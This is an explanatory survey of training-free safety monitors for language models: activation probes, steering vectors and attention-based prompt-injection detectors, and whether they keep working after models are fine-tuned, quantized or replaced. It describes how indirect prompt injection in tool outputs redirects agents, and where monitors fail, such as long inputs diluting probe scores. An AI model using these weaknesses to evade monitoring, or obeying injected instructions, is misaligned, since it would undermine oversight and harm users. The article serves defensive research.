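# Training-free safety methods for finished language models, and how far they can be trusted on models they were not tested on

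## What a safety retrofit is, and what counts as an unseen model

A safety retrofit is a detector or an intervention that someone adds to a finished language model without training it further. A detector reads numbers from inside the model while it runs and raises a flag when they resemble those that dangerous requests produce. An intervention changes some of those numbers, for example to make the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Google already uses detectors of this kind to catch cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that contributed to them.

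A builder fits a retrofit to one particular model, but models rarely stay the same. Companies compress them to save money, customers adapt them to their own work, and developers replace them. How far anyone can trust a retrofit after such a change depends on the kind of change and on what counts as still working.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present this computation as a running sum. Each token position has one vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from a feed-forward block:

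$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^l = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^{l-1}$ is the stream at one position as it enters layer $l$, and $X^{l-1}$ contains the streams at that position and all earlier ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights, which add up to 1, over that token and all earlier ones. It then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the token's stream. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

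The vector that the model computes at a given layer and token is an activation. Activations differ from one prompt to the next. The model's own weights, which are the numbers that training sets, stay the same for every prompt. (The attention weights of the previous paragraph are a different thing, despite the name, and the model computes them afresh each time.)

Most people who use a model see only the text it produces. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where an evaluator can send queries and look at outputs, from white-box access, which includes activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently get black-box access. A model's developer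 and anyone who can download its weights can therefore use a retrofit that reads or changes activations, but an independent auditor of a closed model usually can't.

Because of that restriction, outside researchers work on models they can download, often small ones. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 papers and found that only around half of the methods had been tested on any open model of 12 billion parameters or more.

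### How a finished model keeps changing

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for instance to make a general model follow one company's style. Like the original training, it uses gradients. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning, and the most widely adopted of the cheap forms according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). It leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product the model adds to it:

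$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} = W + sBA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. An operator can keep the addition as a separate adapter or merge it permanently into $W$.

Quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision, commonly 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, so the model needs less memory to run. Good quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs nearly the same. Some operators train an adapter on top of a quantized model, a technique called QLoRA.

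### Detectors, interventions and how to score them

The most common detector is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The coefficients form a vector, and the total measures how far the activation extends in that vector's direction.

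A simple way to get such a direction is to average the activations from harmful prompts, average those from harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector $v$ can also be used to intervene. While the model is running, the operator replaces an activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Used this way, $v$ is called a steering vector. A detector leaves the model's answer unchanged and relies on another part of the system to act on the flag, whereas an intervention changes what the model writes and can damage answers that had nothing wrong with them.

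Recall is the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Suppose a detector gives four harmful prompts the scores 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless prompts the scores 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. If the operator flags everything above 5, recall is three of four, or 75%, and the false positive rate is one of five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would remove the false positive but reduce recall to 50%.

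AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold. The example has twenty pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the harmful prompt scores higher in seventeen of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1.

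AUROC is convenient for comparisons, but it can hide two problems. First, most traffic is harmless, so a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. Recall at a very low false positive rate is therefore the more useful measure in practice. Second, scores can drift when the model changes. If a change added 2 to every score in the example above, the AUROC would still be 0.85 and recall at the old threshold would still be 75%, but the false positive rate would double to 40%.

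### What "training-free" covers

Methods like these are often called "training-free", but researchers do not agree on what the term means. Si and colleagues define it strictly, requiring that a method work "without gradient-based optimization" of either the model or any added component, such as a separate classifier.

A difference of averages easily passes this test. A probe fitted by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, normally fails because an optimizer finds its coefficients by following gradients. The Gemini probes also fail, since Kramár and colleagues fitted them with 1,000 rounds of gradient descent. Yet a linear logistic probe is nearly the same as a difference of averages, since both are single directions computed from labelled activations.

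Other researchers use the word "training" differently. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) puts logistic-regression probes under the heading "no gradient training", presumably because the text encoder underneath stays frozen. It also describes its own classifiers, which a formula computes directly from as many as 8,192 labelled examples, as computed and "not trained". *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) builds a detector with linear discriminant analysis, another formula that needs no gradients, but calls that step training.

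Kawasaki and Lee also dispute the claim by Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) that their earlier method, *Attention Tracker*, is training-free. It monitors certain attention heads for signs of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. To choose the heads, Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 sentences, added an attack phrase to a copy of each, and compared the heads' behaviour on the two sets. Kawasaki and Lee point out that this is a small labelled training set. The method uses no gradients, so it meets the strict definition of training-free, but it still depends on how well those sentences represent the attacks it will encounter.

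Closed-form weight edits pose a different difficulty because they change the model without training it. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a steering vector into small changes to selected weight matrices, using a formula that gives the changes in one step. The paper calls these updates "training-free". The strict definition allows this, and it also covers a similar edit in the survey by Si and colleagues. But a probe fitted before the edit is then applied to a model with different weights.

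The strict definition has trouble with at least two more methods:

- *GradSafe* (2024) detects unsafe prompts by analysing the gradients they produce, and updates nothing. It passes if the rule is "no gradient-based optimization". It fails if the rule is "no computing of gradients", and Si and colleagues state both.
- Their table of training-free methods includes one that uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into more interpretable parts. Somebody has to train that network first, ordinarily with gradients.

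A definition based on gradients thus sorts methods by how they are computed, which gives little indication of whether they will hold up later. From here on, we use "training-free" more broadly, for any method that can be built without training the model's own weights. Logistic probes, discriminant analysis, Attention Tracker and closed-form edits all count. For each method, it still matters how many labelled examples it needed and where they came from.

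The advantages of a safety retrofit are mostly practical. Si and colleagues list low cost, quick deployment, easy rollback and the ability to respond to a new attack without waiting for retraining. Rollback is simplest for a probe or a steering vector, which an operator can switch off, whereas undoing a weight edit means restoring the old weights.

Probes also add very little compute, because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes matched or beat classifiers made from full language models while using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model brought the error rate below that of either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

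The drawback of a probe is that it depends on one model. Duan (2026) writes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that a probe is tied to the internal geometry of a specific checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights, whereas a filter that reads only text can be moved between models with little trouble.

### Four kinds of unseen model

"It works on models it was not built on" can refer to four quite different situations.

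The mildest change is compression, in which the operator quantizes the same model. Every layer keeps its position and size, and only the precision of the numbers changes.

The next kind of unseen model is a fine-tuned descendant of a tested one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it inherits the other's weights before further training, quantization or merging; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of layers or the width of the residual stream, so a probe trained on the original model will still run on the descendant and return scores, with no error message if those scores have become worthless. Duan stresses that this failure stays invisible until someone measures again.

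The developer's next version is harder to classify. It may be built from the old weights, which makes it a descendant under a new name. Or the developer may have started over with a different architecture and different data, in which case the shared brand name is no evidence that the internals are similar. With a closed model, outsiders often cannot tell which happened.

The most distant case is a model from another family, such as Mistral for a probe built on Llama. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) explains why a probe built on one model can't be used directly on another. Models differ in depth, so there may be no matching layer. They also differ in width. The residual stream has 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe with 4,096 coefficients can't be applied to the Qwen model. Mistral-7B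 has the same width as Llama-3.1-8B, so the probe can be run on it, but nothing guarantees that the 500th number in one model is related to the 500th in the other.

Ferrando and colleagues give a toy example of a network that only multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second. Rotating the intermediate vector and building the reverse rotation into the second matrix leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the intermediate values change, so a probe fitted to the old values would misread the new ones. Real models are more complicated, but two that behave alike can still store the same information in different coordinates. Using a probe on a different model family therefore requires some form of translation.

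Unseen inputs are a separate problem, in which the model stays the same but the text changes. Researchers call this distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues found, for example, that probes fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones. Unseen models and unseen inputs often occur together. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts and then uses it on contracts, a probe could fail because of either the new weights or the new text. Duan isolates the effect of the weights by running the old and new models on the same test prompts.

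### Three ways for a signal to survive

Claims that a safety signal "survives" a change of model are just as ambiguous.

In the strictest sense, a detector transfers to an unseen model if it still works there with the same coefficients and preferably the same threshold. An operator who updates the model without changing the detector is relying on this.

A weaker reading is that the information is still in the activations, so a newly fitted detector could find it. Duan's experiments show that this can be true even when the old detector performs poorly. In 42 cases where Duan compared old probes with new ones fitted on the updated model, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The updated model still represented the distinction, but in a slightly different direction from the one the old probe used. Bakker and Louizos find something similar between separate models,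 where a transferred probe can fail although the property remains easy to detect in the target. These results are encouraging for researchers studying the representation, but they don't protect an operator who is still running the old probe.

In the remaining sense, pushing the activations along the direction still changes what the model does. Even very good detection does not establish this. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested it with an example from behavioural economics, whether a gambler's earlier gain or loss is already settled or still only on paper. They computed the direction in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, as the difference between average activations across 756 matched pairs of prompts, and it separated the two situations on new prompts as well. Then they used it to steer the model on 648 prompts that asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000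 Swiss francs. The median bet did not move at any strength they tried. The average rose by about 7 francs when they pushed one way and by about 12 when they pushed equally hard the other way, whereas a working control would have moved it in opposite directions.

This result covers one small model and one rather exotic property, so it shows that detection and control can diverge, but not how often. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, a case closer to safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best separated the cases was a poor steering vector, and pushing along it caused refusals and repetition. An average of four separately fitted probes separated the cases less well but steered better. Anyone who reuses a steering vector on a changed model therefore has to measure the model's behaviour again, even if the vector still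 cleanly separates the two groups of prompts.

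## Attention patterns as a warning signal

A language model receives its instructions and the material to work on as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture reliably separates the two. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding an instruction in the material, which the model may follow instead of the user's. The risk is greatest when the model works as an agent, calling tools such as an email search or a list of bank transactions and acting on what they return. Anyone who can write an email or calendar entry that the agent will read can then try to direct it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

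One defence is to screen every tool output and drop the suspicious ones. If the screen drops a harmless output by mistake, the agent can't finish the user's task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a banking tool that returned only a short confirmation that a password had changed. PIGuard, a published detector, gave this message the highest possible attack score. Liu tested fifteen detectors that read only text, and their false positive rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to more than 90%.

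Attention Tracker ignores the wording of the text and measures where the model's attention goes.

### How Attention Tracker works

The method reads each head's attention weights for the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first output token. Hung and colleagues found that in certain heads the user's instruction gets much more of this weight when the data are harmless than when they contain an injected instruction. They called this shift the distraction effect.

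The focus score measures it for one head. If $A^{l,h}(I)$ is the total weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the tokens of the instruction, and $A^{l,h}(D)$ is the total it gives to the data, then

$$FS^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)}$$

The two totals usually add up to less than 1, because some of the weight goes to tokens in neither part, such as the markers for the start of a user's turn. Dividing by the sum removes the direct effect of those tokens. Kawasaki and Lee note that this formula comes from the method's public code. The original paper defines the score as the attention on the instruction alone.

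Most heads show no clear distraction effect, so the next step is to find those that do. The builder computes every head's focus score on a set of harmless examples and a set of attacks, then takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each set. A head qualifies if

$$\mu_{\text{harmless}} - k\,\sigma_{\text{harmless}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + k\,\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

with $k = 4$ by default. Suppose a head averages 0.75 on harmless examples and 0.25 on attacks. If both standard deviations are 0.05, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is 0.45, and the head qualifies. If they are 0.08, the sides become 0.43 and 0.57, and it doesn't. The rule therefore demands a wide and very consistent gap. It also works in one direction only, since a head whose focus on the instruction rises under attack can never qualify.

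Few heads pass, and in Llama-3-8B Hung and colleagues kept only about 0.3% of the 1,024 heads, or roughly three. The number of heads kept affects the AUROC a good deal. On one of their test sets, these few heads gave an AUROC of 0.986, while averaging over all heads gave 0.821. Raising $k$ to 5 left about one head, and the AUROC fell to 0.869.

To check a new prompt, the detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and flags the prompt if the average is below a threshold. This requires no extra run of the model, but it can use a lot of memory because ordinary code for reading attention weights stores them for every pair of tokens in every head. Kawasaki and Lee measured a rise in peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a 2,048-token prompt. The method needs only the last token's attention weights, so code that stores only those could avoid most of this increase.

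Suppose a detector uses one head and flags any prompt with a focus score below 0.5. On a harmless prompt, the head puts 0.30 of its attention on the instruction and 0.10 on the data, so the focus score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and the prompt passes. An injection in the data reverses the two figures, so the score drops to 0.25 and the detector correctly flags it. If the agent instead calls a tool that returns several pages of harmless account records, the head puts 0.08 on the instruction and 0.32 on this long output. The score is then 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20, and the detector wrongly flags the records. Any threshold that catches the attack would also flag the records, because they score lower than the attack.

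### Do the same heads work on every dataset?

Hung and colleagues considered this problem and thought it minor. They gave Llama 3 the same instruction with increasingly long data and found that the score fell only slowly. They also made the stronger claim that a head which shows the distraction effect on one dataset will show it on another. On that basis, they chose the heads using 30 generated sentences and used them everywhere.

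On Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of five text tasks such as grammar correction and spam detection, the AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for all five models tested. On a second collection of prompts, published by the company deepset, it ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later trained their own detector on the same ratio, computed for every head. In *BASIS*, they report near-perfect detection of injections across four tasks and six models.

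However, both original tests used fairly short, single-turn prompts, and one closely resembled the examples used to choose the heads. The deepset collection has no user instructions, so Hung and colleagues added an order to say a meaningless word, the same kind of order they had used when selecting the heads. When they tried fourteen different instructions on a small Qwen model, the AUROC ranged from 0.893 to 0.979, and the order to say a meaningless word scored highest. Even the lowest figure is good, but the variation suggests that the published numbers somewhat overstate the method's performance.

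Kawasaki and Lee ran the first test in a realistic agent setting. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with simulated tools and some of the tool outputs contain injections. For each case, they computed the focus score at the step where the agent processes the relevant tool output, treating the user's task as the instruction and the tool output as the data. They kept the five model families of the original study and chose the attention heads using the same kind of generated sentences. They also tested agent data from InjecAgent, which covers a range of user-facing tools, and LLMail-Inject, which consists of emails that contestants wrote to attack a simulated email assistant.

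AUROC of Attention Tracker with heads chosen from generated sentences:

| Test data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-1.5B | Gemma-2-9B | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

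On AgentDojo, detection was close to chance for every model family except Gemma, so the claim that the heads work on any dataset fails in the setting where a detector would be most useful.

Kawasaki and Lee tested only 51 AgentDojo cases. They ran short of graphics memory and used two of the benchmark's four parts, with 25 cases from banking and 26 from the workplace chat program Slack. According to *SecOPD* (2026), the full benchmark has 949 combinations of a user task and an injection, 249 of them in those two parts. If about half of the 51 cases contained attacks, a detector that guessed at random would score between roughly 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of such tests. The four low results, including Qwen's 0.39, all fall in that range, so the differences between them may be due to chance. But a detector whose true AUROC was near 0.97 would almost never score 0.53 on 51 cases, so the results still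 show a sharp drop in performance, although the sample is too small to measure the drop precisely.

Errors in the original software can't explain the drop either, because Kawasaki and Lee corrected two of them before running their tests. Most of the models expect a special marker at the start of the prompt, and the public code inserted it twice. This shifted every later token by one place, so the code misplaced the boundary between instruction and data. The code also added one token to the measured length of each part. On the deepset prompts, the corrected version matched the published AUROC for four of the models and fell short only for Llama-3-8B, at 0.92 instead of 0.99.

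Their explanation is that tool outputs are long and structured. AgentDojo prompts are much longer than deepset prompts, and in Llama-3-8B the focus scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlap, as in the account records example. This explanation is plausible, but the two datasets differ in many ways besides length, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

A larger test on newer models gave scores well above chance but well below the original ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared 2,000 injected prompts with 1,000 harmless ones, in a format that clearly separates the user's task from the outside content. Attention Tracker reached an AUROC of 0.794 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.707 on Gemma-4-26B, and it did much better on injections the model followed than on those it ignored. Like Hung and colleagues, Gupta and Tembey chose the attention heads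 using synthetic attacks.

Detectors that read only text have similar trouble with new kinds of input. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark of emails, tables and code at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. The best detector on AgentDojo, which caught 82.2%, was trained on agent-style inputs. Liu concludes that the most important factor is whether the training inputs had the same form as the text the detector will check.

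### Giving each head its own weight

Attention Tracker discards most of the information in the focus scores. It treats a head that barely qualifies the same as an excellent one, and it ignores every head that shifts the other way. Kawasaki and Lee propose an alternative, AttnDA, that uses all the heads and gives each a weight:

$$g = \sum_{l,h} w_{l,h}\, FS^{l,h}, \qquad w_{l,h} = \frac{\mu_{\text{attack}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{(1-\varepsilon)\left(\sigma^2_{\text{harmless}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attack}}\right) + \varepsilon}$$

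The means and variances are those of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. A high value of $g$ indicates an attack. For example, if a head's mean focus score falls from 0.75 to 0.25 under attack, with a variance of 0.01 in each group, its weight without $\varepsilon$ is −0.50 / 0.02 = −25. A high focus score in this head is therefore strong evidence against an attack. A head whose mean rises from 0.40 to 0.50 with the same variances gets a weight of +5. Attention Tracker would discard this head, while AttnDA uses a high score in it as weak evidence of an attack.

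AttnDA uses only the statistics that Attention Tracker already collects. Kawasaki and Lee fitted it on some AgentDojo cases and tested it on others, where its average AUROC was 0.94, with every model between 0.88 and 0.97. Giving Attention Tracker examples from the same benchmark was not enough to make its original rule work well. Choosing its heads from the same AgentDojo cases raised its average AUROC only from 0.57 to 0.62, and lowered the result for Gemma from 0.83 to 0.53.

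The weights may explain this. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads had positive weights on AgentDojo, meaning that their focus on the instruction rose under attack, and these heads made up 27.1% of the total squared weight. On the other datasets the figure was at most 3.6%. *Heads of Security* (2026) offers loosely related evidence that heads play different roles. It uses learned gates to adjust the attention of individual heads so that a model resists injections. Most heads shifted attention away from untrusted content, but a minority shifted attention towards it, and these appeared to help the model detect the injection.

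AttnDA did well on AgentDojo only when it was fitted on examples from AgentDojo. It scored 0.62 there when fitted on the generated sentences, and between 0.62 and 0.65 when fitted on any of the three other datasets. The weights it learned on AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned elsewhere. An operator using AttnDA to protect an agent therefore needs labelled examples from that agent's own kind of work. Across all twelve pairings of a training set with a different test set, AttnDA averaged 0.79, modestly better than Attention Tracker's 0.75. When both methods had examples from the dataset they were tested on, Attention Tracker did better on deepset and LLMail-Inject.

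The 0.94 also warrants caution because Kawasaki and Lee estimated a mean and a variance for each of several hundred heads from only part of their 51 cases. When they repeated the fit on resampled data, about a quarter of the heads in Qwen2-1.5B did not reliably keep the same sign. Their 95% interval for the average AUROC runs from about 0.84 to 1.00, but it reflects only the uncertainty from the test cases, not from the small training set. The other agent datasets have weaknesses too. InjecAgent supplied 992 attacks but only 16 harmless cases, and a language model produced the harmless emails for LLMail-Inject by removing the attacks from the real ones.

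More complicated versions did worse outside their training data. Kawasaki and Lee tried a version that also accounts for how the heads vary together. Trained on AgentDojo with the Qwen model, it reached 0.92 on AgentDojo but only 0.41 on InjecAgent, whereas AttnDA reached 0.88 and 0.84. A logistic-regression probe on the final layer's activations also transferred poorly, averaging 0.58 across datasets.

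### Reading the output of the heads

Two recent methods use the vectors that the heads output instead of their attention weights. They are meant to detect harmful requests from the user, including jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals). This is a different task from finding instructions hidden in data, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) bases a detector on the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates prompts a model refuses from prompts it answers. It finds this direction by subtracting average activations, as described earlier. The paper reports that even when a jailbreak succeeds, many parts of the model still respond strongly along this direction. The detector measures that response at the end of the user's instruction, before the model writes anything.

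For each head, the detector computes how far the output $o$ extends along the refusal direction $r$, and compares the result with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for harmless prompts:

$$z = \frac{\langle o, r \rangle - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A score of 2 means that the head responds two standard deviations more strongly than it typically does to a harmless prompt. The builder keeps the components whose scores on harmful and harmless examples overlap by less than 30%. For a new prompt, the detector averages the $m$ highest scores from these components and raises a flag if the average exceeds a threshold. The method requires no gradients, but it does require labelled examples to select the components and to set $m$ and the threshold.

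Yin and colleagues tested the detector with seven models on ten datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, three of which focus on jailbreaks and similar attacks. They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Each F1 score combines precision (for harmful prompts, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on these balanced datasets. The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals, averaged over the ten datasets and weighted by size.

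| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector | Components averaged | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 115 of 295 | 2.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 577 of 635 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 38 of 952 | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 151 of 722 | 4.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 875 of 1,055 | 1.26 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 456 of 569 | 1.80 |
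| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 347 of 749 | 1.72 |

The detector beat the model's own refusals in every case, and on Llama-3-8B it slightly beat WildGuard, a dedicated safety model that scored 0.880. But its accuracy depends on the model and doesn't always improve with model size. Across the three Gemma models, accuracy falls as size increases.

Part of the variation comes from the mix of datasets. SALAD-Bench makes up about 39% of the test prompts, and Llama-2-7B scored 0.649 on it while every other model scored above 0.94. This accounts for most of Llama-2-7B's low average. Scores varied more on ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, from 0.437 for Gemma-2-27B to 0.804 for Llama-3-8B.

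The settings vary even more than the scores. Yin and colleagues tuned $m$ and the threshold separately for each model, and the best $m$ ranged from 38 components to 875. They suggest that a small subset is generally enough, but in three of the seven models the best setting averaged over at least 80% of the candidate components. Although the method carried over to seven models, its settings did not, so someone with a new model would have to repeat the whole procedure with fresh labelled data.

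False alarms remain a serious problem on difficult prompts. Yin and colleagues ran the Llama-3-8B version on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems tend to refuse. It accepted 41.8% of them and wrongly flagged the rest. It still did better than the undefended model, which accepted 32.9%, and two other training-free methods, which accepted 29.0% and 5.3%.

*AISA* (Song, Xie and Yin, 2026) fits a small linear classifier to the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt. It ranks the heads by accuracy on validation data, keeps the best 16, and averages their estimated probabilities that the prompt is harmful. The classifiers are trained by gradient descent, so AISA does not meet the strict definition of training-free, although the model itself stays frozen. AISA also uses the average probability to control the answer. Below 0.4 the model responds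 normally, above 0.85 AISA forces a refusal, and in between it makes a refusal gradually more likely.

Song and colleagues used 12 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and report detection accuracy on 13 datasets for five of them. The averages were 89.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 90.1% for Mistral-7B, 91.3% for Qwen3-8B, 91.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 92.1% for Llama-2-13B. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which they prompted to do the same job, averaged 92.0%. Five of the 13 datasets are the mixture that AISA trained on and the four datasets that make it up, although the test prompts were separate. On the other eight, the Llama-3.1-8B version averaged 93.1% and GPT-5-mini 94.0%, so AISA held up well on unfamiliar datasets. Among these eight, it did worst on AEGIS-2, a manually labelled safety benchmark, where the five models scored between 70% and 75%.

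The training examples also strongly affected the results here. All the trainable methods in the comparison did better when trained on Song and colleagues' own mixture of about 14,000 prompts than on AEGIS-2, which has more than twice as many. Song and colleagues attribute half of AISA's success to the dataset.

Song and colleagues also looked for the same signal in four variants of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard model, a version with extra safety training, an "uncensored" version tuned without safety data, and a version deliberately tuned to drop ethical limits. They trained classifiers on each variant and measured the cosine similarity between the classifiers' coefficients, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Many similarities exceeded 0.265, a level that two random vectors with this many entries would rarely reach. They conclude that the models share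 an awareness of harmful intent that comes from their original training and survives later tuning.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A similarity of 0.265 is unlikely to arise by chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so two classifiers can be this similar and still disagree about many prompts. The best heads also tended to be in higher layers in the strongly safety-tuned models than in the others. Song and colleagues trained new classifiers for each variant, so they showed that the information was still there but did not test whether one variant's classifiers would work unchanged on another.

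## Linear probes, and what happens when the inputs change

The classifiers in AISA are linear probes attached to attention heads, whereas most probes read the residual stream. The accuracy of linear probes on text unlike their training examples varies greatly, even when the model stays the same.

### Building a probe

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, describe a typical procedure. They ran 500 labelled prompts, half safe and half unsafe, through a frozen model and recorded each prompt's activation at every layer. For each layer, they computed a direction that separates the two groups and measured its AUROC on 100 other prompts. They then fitted a linear classifier at the layer with the highest AUROC.

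The simplest direction is the difference of means, the subtraction of averages described earlier:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

A new activation $x$ gets the score $v \cdot x$. The builder can put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two groups, or set it so that only a chosen share of harmless prompts scores above it.

Logistic regression instead searches for coefficients $w$ and an offset $b$ that turn the score into a good estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful:

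$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

An optimizer adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize the following loss, in which $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one:

$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(x_i)) \,\right] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalizes large coefficients. Without this penalty, the probe could fit quirks of the training examples, because it usually has more coefficients than there are examples.

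Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (2, 0) and (4, 4), and two harmless ones give (0, 0) and (2, 4). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Each prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with (2, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the score. The harmful prompts score 4 and 8, and the harmless ones score 0 and 4. One prompt from each group scores 4, so no threshold separates the groups.

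Logistic regression can do better by using the second number as a correction. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -2$, both harmful prompts get a total of 2 and both harmless prompts get −2. The estimated probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all four prompts correctly.

Suppose that users start writing more formally, and that this adds 3 to the second number of every activation. The logistic totals all fall by 3, so both harmful prompts drop to −1 and the probe misses them. The difference-of-means scores stay the same, but only by luck, since a change in the first number would have changed the scores of both probes. A fitted probe relies on whatever relationships hold among its training activations, and these may not hold for other text.

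Linear discriminant analysis, which Ermellino and colleagues used to choose the layer, makes a similar correction with a formula. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of a matrix that describes how the numbers vary together within each group. If the numbers vary independently and by equal amounts, the result points in the same direction as the plain difference of means.

Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each domain and each language, so their scores measure how well a probe works on the kind of text it was fitted to. The probes reached F1 scores above 0.9 in finance, regulation and law with the best models, but only about 0.8 on social media.

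### Turning many token scores into one

A prompt produces one activation for every token, but the operator needs a single score for the whole text. If $s_j = w \cdot x_j$ is the score of token $j$ and the text has $n$ tokens, the common choices are:

| Method | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Attention weighting | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, with $a_j = e^{q \cdot x_j} / \sum_k e^{q \cdot x_k}$ |

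In the last row, the probe also learns a vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts. The probe's attention is separate from the model's own attention heads.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens works badly when the harmful part is a small share of the text. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the average is (200 − 80) / 100 = 1.2, and the probe flags it. If the user sends the same request inside a 1,000-token document, the average is (200 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.78, and the probe does not flag it.

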